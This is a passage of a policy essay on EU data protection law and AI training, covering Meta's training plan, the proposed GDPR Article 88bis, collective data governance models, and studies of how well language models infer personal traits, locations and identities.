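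The scraping guidelines are a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026. They do not cover a company's use of data it already holds, such as posts on its social network or conversations with its chatbot. The 2024 opinion covers both this and scraping. A chatbot company can notify the woman and give her a simple way to object, which a scraper usually cannot do. But the company could just as easily have asked for her consent, and she has more reason to expect privacy in a conversation than on a blog.

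### Health data that slip into the training set

Suppose she adds a blog post about her rash. For her own post, the developer can invoke the Article 9 exception for data that a person has manifestly made public. That exception does not cover a post in which her sister mentions the suspected lupus. Software that copies millions of pages will collect many posts like her sister's, and filters will miss some of them. On a strict reading, copying those posts would be unlawful no matter how careful the developer was.

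The Board looks for a way around this in *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search engines. A search engine operator cannot check every page for sensitive data before linking to it. The EU's Court of Justice held that the Article 9 prohibition applies to the operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. The Board would let an AI developer use this reasoning only for sensitive data collected despite serious efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to filter before collecting, delete any sensitive data it finds afterwards, test whether the model reveals such data, and keep monitoring the model's outputs.

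The comparison with search engines is weak. When a search engine removes a link, a search for the person's name no longer leads to the page. An AI developer that receives a similar request can filter the model's answers, but usually cannot remove the information from the model. The Board partly recognises this, since it insists that the ruling is not a general exemption and that each developer must show relevant similarities with a search engine.

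The reasoning fits private chatbot conversations even less well. A chatbot company knows that users ask about their health, so unless it screens out those messages before training, it can hardly claim that it trained on them by accident.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

After training, the GDPR applies to the model itself only if the model still contains personal data. According to the European Data Protection Board, personal data can remain "absorbed" in the model's numbers, and the model is not anonymous if someone can extract the data by means that people are reasonably likely to use. Developers, who have a reason to deny that their models contain personal data, therefore cannot rely solely on the fact that a model is a set of numbers with no entry for any person.

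A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it directly, or obtain them by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person in the training data, so a model that readily outputs a single rare name and diagnosis would fail. Regulators consider the cost and time an attacker would need, the technology available and who has access to the model. A model that anyone can download may have to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's staff can use. Some models can never qualify, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

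The company has to document its claim. Regulators will want to know how it selected and filtered the data and which attacks it tested. A successful test is evidence only about the attacks it included. If the documents do not support the claim, the regulator can conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Many general-purpose chatbots would probably fail this standard, since they can answer questions about named people whose details were in the training data. A company running a model that fails needs a legal basis for continuing to use the personal data inside it, and people can assert their rights over those data.

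### If the training was unlawful

Whether a model still contains personal data also affects the consequences of unlawful training. If it does, and the same company goes on to use it, regulators decide case by case how far the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If another company uses the model, it should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully. A hospital that licenses a model to talk to patients would have to check more thoroughly than a shop that licenses one to describe shoes, because the risks to the people concerned are greater. Both should take into account any breach that a court or regulator has already found.

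The Board considers that the GDPR no longer applies to running a model once the developer has made it anonymous, so the earlier breach does not make its later use unlawful. The GDPR still applies to any new personal data that users type in.

This last rule follows from the GDPR's definition of personal data, but it could reward a company for breaking the law. A developer that trains on people's data unlawfully and then anonymises the model may keep most of what it gained, whereas the American deletion orders were meant to remove that gain. European regulators can still fine the company for the training itself, and the test for anonymity is strict enough that it should prevent many developers from keeping their models this way.

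### Meta's plan and the Cologne ruling

In spring 2024, Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train AI on their public posts from 26 June, relying on legitimate interest. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries. Meta paused the plan in mid-June at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which sent its questions to the European Data Protection Board less than three months later.

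In April 2025, Meta announced a revised plan to train AI on adults' public posts and comments and on people's conversations with its AI assistant, but not on private messages between friends. Users would receive a notice with a link to an objection form, and training would begin on 27 May. On 21 May, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) described changes Meta had made on its recommendation, including clearer notices, a simpler form and more protective filtering. The DPC asked for a report on how well the measures worked and did not try to stop the training. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which reviews its supervision of AI since 2021, has chapters on legal basis, the right to object and children, all of which mattered in this case.

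The consumer advice centre of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction against Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. It held that Meta was pursuing a legitimate purpose and could not achieve it equally well by less intrusive means, because training requires large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full.

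The court thought Meta's interest outweighed those of the users. The posts were already public and search engines could find them. Meta had committed to removing direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private. The court accepted that people who had posted before Meta announced its plans in 2024 might not have expected the training, but did not consider this decisive. It also noted that the DPC had taken no action against Meta.

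The training data would inevitably include sensitive facts that users had posted about other people. Drawing on the search engine case, the court reasoned that the Article 9 prohibition would take effect for such a person only once she asked Meta to remove her data. This is more lenient than the approach the Board proposed for scraping a year later, which requires developers to filter out sensitive data without waiting for a request. The court's reasoning on this point is also the least persuasive part of the ruling, because someone without an account gets no notice from Meta and may never learn that a friend's post about her illness was in the training data.

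The consumer centre had also argued that Meta was combining data from Facebook and Instagram in breach of the Digital Markets Act. The court disagreed because Meta was not linking a particular user's data across the two services. It acknowledged the lack of much case law on the question.

The ruling is a weak precedent on whether the training was lawful, because it came from urgent proceedings in which the court made only a preliminary assessment. It still had practical effects. Days later, Hamburg's data protection commissioner dropped the idea of an urgent order against Meta. In August 2025, after the training had begun, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected an application by the Dutch foundation SOMI as not urgent, without deciding whether the training was lawful.

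### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. The article would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless the data subject's interests override theirs or another law requires consent. It would also have required safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

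Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person who objects to processing based on legitimate interest has to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. The Commission's version would have let her object to AI training without giving a reason.

Agence Europe (2026) reports that the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the article in a joint opinion in February 2026, on condition that it came with safeguards. EU governments were less enthusiastic. In comments to the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia objected that the new articles raised concerns about the GDPR's technological neutrality, the idea that the same rules apply whatever technology a company uses.

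The governments' first draft dropped several of the Commission's other changes, including a narrower definition of personal data. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But the draft kept the AI article, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warned that this article could create "a presumption that large-scale data reuse is acceptable".

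The second draft, dated 15 April, rejected the article. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, was premature. At the end of June, governments took the package off their agenda after a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech association AAVIT.

Ireland took over the presidency of the Council in July, and by September a leaked draft had restored the provision as Article 88bis. In ETUCE's statement *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), Europe's teachers' unions urged governments to reject it. noyb's founder Max Schrems warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use" (quoted in The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026). The governments included Article 88bis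 in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October, published as document ST 14756/2026.

Reports conflict on how Germany voted. noyb's *AI* (2026) claims that the Council approved the text with Germany's support, but Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Rudl is probably right about the vote, because his account is more specific and explains that Germany wanted an impact assessment first. But the objections he describes do not concern AI training, so Germany may have supported Article 88bis while opposing the package as a whole.

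Talks between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

### Whether the balancing test survives

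The sharpest disagreement about Article 88bis is over its effect on the balancing test. noyb claims that the article would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. KIberblick instead reads it as allowing companies to process personal data for AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which includes the balancing test. Rudl also reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis.

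| | GDPR today | Commission's Article 88c | Council's Article 88bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible, as the Board's opinion confirms | Named expressly | Named expressly |
| Balancing test | Required | Required | Required through Article 6(1)(f) |
| Right to object | The person gives reasons and the company may have compelling grounds to refuse | Unconditional | As under Article 21 today, but for AI processing on any legal basis |
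| Leftover special-category data | No specific exception for AI | New exception with safeguards | New exception for data that nobody collected deliberately |

On this reading, noyb overstates its case, because a company that trained on children's medical records could not defend itself simply by showing that it was building an AI system. noyb is more convincing when it says that the Council's safeguards add little. They refer to the existing right to object and the general duty to take technical and organisational measures, both of which already apply when a company relies on legitimate interest. They would add something where a company relies on another legal basis, such as a contract, because Article 21 does not normally give people a right to object there. But the Council's version is clearly weaker than the Commission's on one important point, because it no longer makes the right to object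 unconditional.

EDRi's concern about a presumption is also reasonable. If the law says that companies may process data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, judges might treat the question as largely settled, even though the balancing test formally remains. The effect will depend on regulators and courts, and the Cologne ruling suggests that companies can win under the present wording.

According to KIberblick, the exception for special-category data requires a company that finds such data to delete them or, if this is technically impossible, to keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. This is a weakness because removing data from a trained model is so difficult that the fallback could become the norm for finished models. Information about the woman's lupus could then lawfully remain in the model as long as filters kept it out of the outputs.

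A less noticed provision could let developers avoid the balancing test. Under the Council's new Article 25a, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, do not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. A developer that bought such a dataset would not need a legal basis to train on it, and the people behind the data would have no right to object to the developer's use. The company that replaced the names and sold the data would still have to comply with the GDPR.

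### Whether an objection can replace consent

Supporters of legitimate interest argue that developers cannot obtain consent from everyone whose data appear on the web. The Board agrees that consent will rarely work for scraping, because developers do not know who most of these people are and cannot contact them. Publishing something online does not amount to consent to AI training either. Requiring consent would therefore come close to banning the training of large models on web pages. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank whose funders include large technology companies, defends legitimate interest as a workable alternative that still obliges companies to assess risks and protect people.

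This argument is much weaker for companies that train on their own users' data. Meta could have asked every user for consent instead of just notifying them, and a chatbot company could do the same. Their strongest remaining reason for not asking is that many people would refuse or ignore the question, leaving the companies with less data and perhaps less representative data. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that asking is impossible. Posts about other people are a separate problem, because the person posting cannot consent on their behalf.

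Supporters also want legal certainty. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, criticised an earlier Council draft for moving the AI provision and other reforms into recitals and Board guidance. Recitals explain a law but do not bind in the same way as its articles. Article 88bis would put the AI provision back into the binding text, but this adds only modest certainty if the balancing test survives. Companies would know that building AI can be a legitimate interest, which the Board had already accepted. They would still have to show in each case that they need the data and that people's interests do not outweigh theirs.

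Opponents' main objection is that people no longer decide whether their data is used. A company relying on consent must wait for the woman to agree, but one relying on legitimate interest may begin unless she finds out, understands the notice and objects in time. noyb points out that Article 88bis would also cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and data they entered decades ago. Law professor Douwe Korff examines the existing law and the proposed changes in *The (ab)use of personal and supposedly anonymised data to train AI models*, a paper introduced in Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

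An objection made before training starts protects a person about as well as refusing consent would, provided that she knows about the plan and the company has to comply. An objection made after training achieves as little as a late withdrawal of consent. Even a developer that needs the dataset as a whole should find it hard to show compelling grounds for keeping one person's posts, since leaving them out makes almost no difference to a large model.

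With the Commission's unconditional right to object, she would not have had to make that argument. A long notice period and a duty to honour objections before training, together with that right, would have resolved much of the complaint about timing, at least for people with an account. People whose details appear in someone else's post would still have to find this out themselves. The Board suggests lists where people could register an objection before a developer collects anything, but they would have to identify themselves and the sites concerned to each developer that kept such a list.

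noyb also argues that the change would mainly benefit large American companies, because most European firms have neither as much data nor as much money. This is plausible for companies that already hold decades of posts and messages. But requiring consent could favour the same companies, since a platform with hundreds of millions of accounts can ask its users, while a small developer that relies on web pages has nobody to ask.

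The people whose interests a company weighs in the balancing test usually take part only by objecting individually. An objection can keep a person's data out of the training set, but it gives that person no say in whether the company builds the model or how it uses the model.

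## The view that decisions about data should be collective

Consent and objection both leave each person to decide individually. Supporters of collective decisions think this is a mistake, because data about one person often reveal something about others. People who agree therefore also decide for people who refused or were never asked. Supporters think a group, a representative body or the public should decide what data an organisation may collect and what it may do with them.

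### How one person's data reveal another's

In *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) distinguish three ways someone's privacy can depend on other people: through her ties to them, her similarities to them and her differences from them.

People's data can be exposed through their family, friends and contacts. An app that reads a phone's address book obtains the names and numbers of people who never installed it. Exposure through relatives' DNA is harder to avoid. In 2018 the geneticist Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated that a DNA database covering 2% of a population would contain a third cousin or closer relative of almost everyone in that population. The same year, Californian police identified the "Golden State Killer" through distant relatives' DNA profiles on genealogy websites.

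Iceland's Supreme Court recognised this kind of dependence in 2003. Parliament had authorised a national database of health records, and a young woman wanted to keep her dead father's records out of it. The court held that she could object on her own behalf, because his records might reveal her own hereditary traits. The database never came into operation.

An observer who relies on similarity assumes that someone shares a trait known in people like her. Insurers have long done this with age. Software can do it with features that nobody thinks of as defining a group, such as the hour at which people type. This is how the chatbot company could estimate that the woman with the rash is depressed. In her review of the article for Jotwell, an online law journal, Natalie Ram notes that people linked by such obscure features may not feel the solidarity that could restrain these inferences.

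People can also stand out because of what others disclose. If most drivers let their insurer track them, those who refuse look as if they have something to hide. Concealing information can attract more scrutiny, since the US National Security Agency has treated encryption as a reason to keep a message.

A family can discuss a DNA test before one of them takes it, but nobody can consult everyone who types at the same hour. Barocas and Levy think limits on mass collection work best for people who stand out. They do not want individuals to have to weigh everyone else's interests before clicking "agree", because people can hardly look after their own.

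### When 1% of people agree

Suppose a company holds the shopping records of a million people and wants to know who has a certain illness, which affects 10% of them. Ten thousand people consent and disclose whether they have it. The other 990,000 refuse. The company uses the volunteers' answers to train a model that predicts from shopping records who has the illness. The model correctly flags 80% of those who are ill and wrongly flags 10% of those who are not. The company then runs the model on everyone who refused.

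| People who refused | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the illness | 79,200 | 19,800 | 99,000 |
| Do not have it | 89,100 | 801,900 | 891,000 |
| Total | 168,300 | 821,700 | 990,000 |

Of the 168,300 people the model flagged, 79,200 (47%) are ill and 89,100 are not. Refusing did not protect either group. Another 19,800 ill people avoided being flagged only because the model made mistakes.

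The example assumes, most importantly, that the company has the refusers' shopping records and may run the model on them. If their refusal had covered those records, or a law had forbidden this use, the model would have flagged none of them. The example also assumes that the volunteers resemble everyone else. People who readily disclose an illness may shop differently, which would make the model less accurate for the rest.

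The results depend heavily on the error rate and on how common the illness is. If the model wrongly flagged only 2% of healthy people, 82% of its flags would be correct. If the illness affected 1% of people and the model kept its original error rates, only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

The number of volunteers matters much less, as long as there are enough to train the model. If 5,000 would have been enough, the rest could have withdrawn without making much difference. The main argument for deciding collectively is that one person's refusal achieves almost nothing, but refusal by nearly everyone would leave the company with too little data to train the model.

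### Relational data governance

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) calls the relation between a person and the organisation collecting their data "vertical", and the relations that data create between people "horizontal". She argues that the law focuses on the vertical relation, although companies collect data largely to exploit the horizontal ones.

In one of her invented cases, Adam regrets having been in a gang. He uploads pictures of his tattoos to a social network and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company trains recognition software on the pictures, and the authorities use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to share his pictures and approves of how the company used them. Better consent procedures for Adam would not help Ben, who was never part of the arrangement.

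Economists might call the effect on Ben an externality, like pollution. Viljoen thinks the comparison is incomplete because a factory's smoke is an unwanted by-product, whereas the company wants predictions about people like Ben.

She also describes a public body and a private company that both collect data on households' water use. A household that fears misuse gains little by refusing, because the collector can learn about that household from similar ones. If many refuse, the public body will plan less well for droughts, and poorer areas with little water will suffer most. Viljoen would accept compulsory collection by the public body if the people affected had a real say in the purposes and conditions of the collection. The company's scheme lets them at best refuse or demand payment, which she does not consider a substitute for having a say.

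This resembles the German census judgment, which let the state compel answers but required a clear statute and safeguards. It also raises the question of why ordinary legislation is not enough. A law against using predicted illnesses to set insurance prices would protect all 990,000 refusers from that use without any new institution. Viljoen could reply that legislatures have left most uses of data to private bargains, and that people need a say in the purposes of data collection as well as protection from its worst results. But her standard, that people should relate to one another as equals, doesn't determine which body should decide or what it should do when a majority favours a use that harms a minority.

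### Predictive privacy

The people flagged in the example have lost their predictive privacy, as Mühlhoff (2023) defines it in *Predictive privacy*. An organisation violates someone's predictive privacy when it predicts personal information about her without her knowledge or against her will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. His second definition concerns society as a whole, which he thinks needs protection against the power that large data processors gain from being able to make such predictions.

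The prediction does not have to be correct to do harm. Mühlhoff describes a "prediction gap" between a statistic about a population and a bet on one person. In the example, 47% of the 168,300 flagged people are ill, so an insurer that charges all of them more is wrong about more than half. Mühlhoff also objects to harmful uses of accurate predictions.

He wants purpose limitation to cover anonymised data and trained models, an idea he later developed with Hannah Ruschemeier. He would also give affected groups collective versions of the GDPR's rights to see, correct and delete data. With the help of regulators and class actions, they could use these rights against a model before anyone applied it to a particular person. Collective rights would suit the 990,000 better than individual ones, since most of them would never learn that the company had flagged them.

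Mühlhoff also suggests limiting consent to cases where the consequences affect only the person consenting. Taken literally, this would rule out consent for almost all AI training. The patient with the rare disease could contribute her conversations only if another rule allowed the project, such as Mühlhoff's proposed list of socially useful purposes.

A defender of individual choice could object that people are entitled to talk about themselves. An identical twin who publishes her genome also publishes her sister's, and anyone who writes about their depression may help software recognise it in others. If everyone affected could veto such disclosures, people would have little freedom to describe their own lives. The fact that one person's data can reveal information about others is therefore a better reason to restrict the organisations that make predictions than to restrict the people who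 disclose things.

### Consent assemblies

A consent assembly would let a small, randomly chosen group decide on behalf of a larger population. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, base the idea on citizens' assemblies, which typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and choose 30 to 200 of the volunteers by lottery. The lottery is weighted so that members resemble the population in age, income and similar characteristics. A consent assembly might also need members with different attitudes to privacy.

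A company or regulator would first submit a written request explaining the planned use and its possible effects. Members would hear from the company and from independent experts, question them, and discuss the request with a neutral facilitator. They could accept it, accept it with conditions or reject it. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support. To keep the number of assemblies manageable, each would consider a purpose, such as measuring advertising, instead of a single company.

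In one of Kyi and colleagues' two scenarios, a start-up wants to train an image generator on photographs that people uploaded to several platforms before such software existed. The assembly includes people who never used the platforms, since they may appear in other people's pictures. It refuses the start-up's request. Kyi and colleagues invented this outcome and have not run an assembly, so the scenario illustrates the procedure but isn't evidence of what real members would decide.

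The nearest real examples are citizens' juries on health data. In 2021, juries in England considered several data systems introduced during the pandemic and were most favourable to OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse patients' records without taking copies away. This suggests that ordinary people can distinguish between technical arrangements that a consent form would barely mention.

Governments do not always follow an assembly's advice. Irish assemblies preceded the referendums that legalised same-sex marriage and abortion. France's 150-member climate convention had less success. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them, and members rated the government's response at about three out of ten on average.

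The 75% threshold also leaves some cases unresolved. If 60% of members favour a use and 40% oppose it, the assembly has no recommendation to make. The law would need a default for such cases, and because some of these questions are so difficult, the default could apply to many of them.

### Data trusts and cooperatives

In *Bottom-up data Trusts*, Delacroix and Lawrence propose data trusts, in which people would pool their rights over their data and a professional trustee with a duty to act in their interests would negotiate terms with companies. There would be many trusts with different aims, and people could switch between them. For example, one trust might allow medical research, while another might refuse all commercial use.

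How collective decisions are in a data trust depends on its rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a trust may let members instruct the trustee or may only let them leave. If they can only leave, joining is an individual choice, much like choosing a pension fund.

Early attempts to set up data trusts have been discouraging. Britain's Open Data Institute ran three pilots in 2018 and 2019, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data in Greenwich. The pilots produced designs and legal advice, but no working trust. In Toronto, Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs planned a waterfront district with extensive sensors and proposed a civic data trust after local opposition. Viljoen criticises the plan for bundling permission to collect data with permission to use them. The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser because other companies in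 the district would not have had to remove identifying details at the point of collection. The public agency responsible for the site rejected the trust in 2019, and Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

A data cooperative is owned by its members, who vote on its rules. In one model, which resembles a credit union, the cooperative analyses its members' data for them and returns the proceeds. According to *Data Cooperatives* (2025), cooperatives are still at an early stage and struggle to reconcile different members' interests, to grow and to keep people involved.

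*From Community Network to Community Data* (2025) gives the Swiss health data cooperative MIDATA as an example. Each member has one vote on how the cooperative runs, but account holders decide individually which studies may use their records. Thousands of people with pollen allergies reported their symptoms through an app that MIDATA developed with partners including University Hospital Zurich. The cooperative has shown that patients can jointly own a research platform, but it has not tested collective consent, because members cannot vote to release an individual's data.

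Members of a cooperative may find it easier to decide together when they share a livelihood. Viljoen mentions Abalobi, a South African platform that helps fishing communities track where their catch is sold and find restaurants to buy it. Fishing cooperatives manage the platform collectively. Fishers know who belongs to the group and what they want from the data, which is rarely true of a chatbot's users.

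Even a well-run trust or cooperative can ignore outsiders. Viljoen observes that private trusts often represent the people who supply data and leave out the people organisations use the results on. In the worked example, the 10,000 volunteers could form a cooperative, vote unanimously to sell the model to an insurer and share the profits. Mühlhoff warns that a community-run cooperative could train models that others use to discriminate against minorities.

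### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their members, lands and cultures. It usually relies on political communities that already exist, so nobody has to create a group and persuade people that it represents them. In Canada, First Nations set out principles of ownership, control, access and possession in 1998, and they run their own health survey.

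A dispute in Arizona shows that individual consent can leave out people whom the research affects. From 1990, members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood for research they understood to be about diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. That conclusion affected every member, including those who had never given blood. In 2010, Arizona State University agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the samples. The Navajo Nation had banned genetic research on its land in 2002, a collective refusal that also prevented willing members from taking part there.

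Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has applied the principle to AI. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of spoken Māori for Te Hiku in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition software and refused to sell them to outside companies. Its licence requires any use of the data to benefit Māori people. But the training data for Whisper, the speech model OpenAI released in 2022, included more than a thousand hours of Māori audio from the web. Te Hiku had no power over recordings outside its own archive.

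### Data altruism in the EU

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, created a register of data altruism organisations. These collect data that people donate for purposes of general interest, such as health research or better public transport. They must be non-profit, keep this work separate from their other activities and report on it every year. By late 2025 only a few had registered.

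These organisations have collective purposes, but each donor consents individually and can withdraw, and nobody asks the other people the donated data might reveal something about. Such an organisation could be a good way for the patient with the rare disease to offer her conversations to researchers, but it would do little for the people flagged in the worked example.

### Who belongs and who may refuse

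In the worked example, the group that decides could be the 10,000 people who supply the data, the whole million, or the 100,000 who are ill. People who are ill have the most at stake, but an organiser can invite them only by finding out who is ill, which many of them want to keep private. Kyi and colleagues suggest surveys that ask people about their vulnerabilities and past experiences of data misuse, but the answers would also be sensitive records.

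Random selection avoids this problem but can miss small groups. If a disease affects one person in 2,000, an assembly of 100 has only about a 5% chance of including a patient. Separate assemblies for particular groups, which Kyi and colleagues also propose, would help where people are willing to identify themselves.

Dissent is harder to accommodate. To protect individual autonomy, Kyi and colleagues would let people opt out of a collective decision. If the assembly approves training, the woman with the rash can keep her conversation out, but the company can still use the model to make predictions about her. If the assembly refuses but people who disagree can still share their data, 1% of the population may be enough to train the model. A collective refusal therefore works only if it binds the company even when some people want to take part.

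### Capture and cost

Companies would have strong reasons to influence these bodies. They know more about the technology than the other participants and can describe a purpose so that it sounds harmless. Kyi and colleagues cite research suggesting that assembly members are good at seeing through such framing, and would have a regulator or privacy group organise the process. But their procedure lets a rejected company revise its proposal and submit it to a new assembly. A company with enough money and patience could repeat this until an assembly agreed, unless the law limited the number of attempts.

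Trusts have a similar weakness if they depend on public supervision. *Terms of Care* (2026), a paper on data governance by disability communities, reports concerns that trusts may reinforce existing power inequalities where data protection authorities lack resources. Maryland's understaffed privacy regulator, for example, would do little to restrain a powerful trustee.

A full citizens' assembly may involve about 100 people for 20 days, or 2,000 days of members' time, and the French convention cost more than €5 million. Individual consent can take more time in total. If a million people each spent ten minutes considering a consent request, they would spend more than 20,000 working days on it. However, an assembly needs funding, whereas users consider consent requests in their own unpaid time. Smaller panels of about 15 people meeting for a day or two would be cheaper, but they could not represent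 a population nearly as well.

### Collective decisions and an individual right

The GDPR gives its rights to individuals. Viljoen reports that when the EU was preparing the Data Governance Act, some commentators feared it would let people hand over rights they are not allowed to give up. The final text states that data subjects cannot waive their GDPR rights. A trustee may help people use their rights, but they cannot lose those rights by joining a trust.

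An assembly's approval is also hard to treat as consent under the GDPR, because the data subject has not given it herself. Kyi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that assemblies could instead recommend default settings that individuals may change. This would fit existing law better, but it would again let a small minority supply enough data for predictions about everyone.

Under the control reading of informational self-determination, a majority has no more right than a company to consent on someone's behalf. A collective refusal is easier to defend, because it can add a safeguard without removing anyone's right to refuse. Legislators could require an assembly's approval before a company trained a high-risk predictive model, and still let each person keep her own data out of an approved one. The woman with the rash would then have some protection against predictions based on other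 people's data. But the patient with the rare disease would lose some control over her own data, since she could contribute it to such a model only if the assembly agreed.

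## Evidence on whether people can foresee what AI will infer about them

Whether notice can make consent informed depends partly on whether people can foresee what software will infer from their data. Defenders of consent want clearer requests and tools that warn people about likely inferences. Barocas and Nissenbaum doubt that any request could be clear enough, because companies discover many predictions and uses only after collecting the data.

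Researchers have measured how well models predict traits, locations and identities, and a few have also asked people to guess what a text reveals. There is less evidence on both questions than on topics such as memorisation. *Position* (2025), a survey of research on privacy and language models, found that only 5.8% of the published work dealt with the indirect inference of personal attributes.

### Predicting traits

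In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 American volunteers to predict traits they already knew from profiles and questionnaires. They reported 88% accuracy in telling gay men from heterosexual men, and 85% in telling Democrats from Republicans. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, so these users could hardly have guessed which likes would reveal their sexual orientation.

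The 88% is the chance that, given one gay man and one heterosexual man, the model would score the gay man higher. It is not the percentage of guesses that were right. Finding the gay men in a population where most men are heterosexual is much harder.

Researchers were predicting age, gender and personality from blogs and social media posts before large language models made such predictions more accurate and easier to produce in large numbers. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that these models could correctly infer private facts. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues tested several models on real Reddit users' posts. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test covered 520 profiles and eight traits, including age, income and birthplace, and GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. Staab and colleagues estimated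 that the models cost a hundredth as much as human investigators and took far less time.

However, the answers treated as correct came from people who had read the profiles, so the test measured how well a model matched a careful human reader, but not whether it noticed things such a reader would miss. It did show that this kind of reading had become cheap enough to apply to almost anyone.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better evidence of the true answers because participants reported their own age, gender and country. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 to remove messages in which people stated demographic facts about themselves, then asked the same model to infer those facts from the remaining messages. The scores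 below combine how often the model's answers were right with the share of each group's members it found, and 1 is perfect.

| Trait | Always giving the most common answer | Simpler statistical model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The country score is less surprising than it looks because Brazilians tend to write in Portuguese. For gender, 66% of the participants were men, so always guessing "man" would have been right 66% of the time. Llama 3.3 was right about 76% of the time, a real but modest improvement. On age, it barely beat the simpler model. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and stronger models may do better.

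The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to treat technical questions as a sign of a male user, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right bracket. Such errors make informed consent harder in a way that accuracy figures don't show. A female programmer may know what her messages reveal about her, but to give informed consent she would also have to foresee what the software will get wrong.

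Some traits are hard for AI to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models transcripts of interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. They then compared the models' personality ratings with the participants' own answers to a standard questionnaire. The highest correlation for any item was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

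After correcting for chance, Zhu and colleagues found almost no agreement between the models' ratings and the right answers. The models often scored above 70% when any rating within one point of the right answer counted as correct, but on a five-point scale, a model that always answered "3" would be within one point of everyone who had not chosen 1 or 5. The models also gave very similar ratings when asked again, which could mislead a company into trusting them. These were small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

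### Locating photographs

General-purpose models can also estimate where someone took a photograph. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, tested them on Google Street View images from around the world. Many had a median error of less than 300 kilometres without specific training for this task. An estimate with an error of that size often reveals the country but not the home.

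Later systems were more precise. *GeoShield* (2025) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model identified the location to street level in 60% of cases. *GEO-Detective* (2025) gave a model extra tools and had it reason in several steps, which improved its accuracy on difficult pictures and cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half.

These figures depend heavily on which pictures were tested. Street View images show roads, signs and buildings, while a photograph of a rash against a white wall may contain no clue to its location. Someone deciding whether to share a picture needs to know how revealing that particular picture is, which she cannot learn from an average over a test set.

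### Naming anonymous authors

A model can identify someone by matching details in her posts with public information, or by recognising her writing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested the first method on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After the links and other direct identifiers were removed, an AI agent with web access tried to identify the users. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

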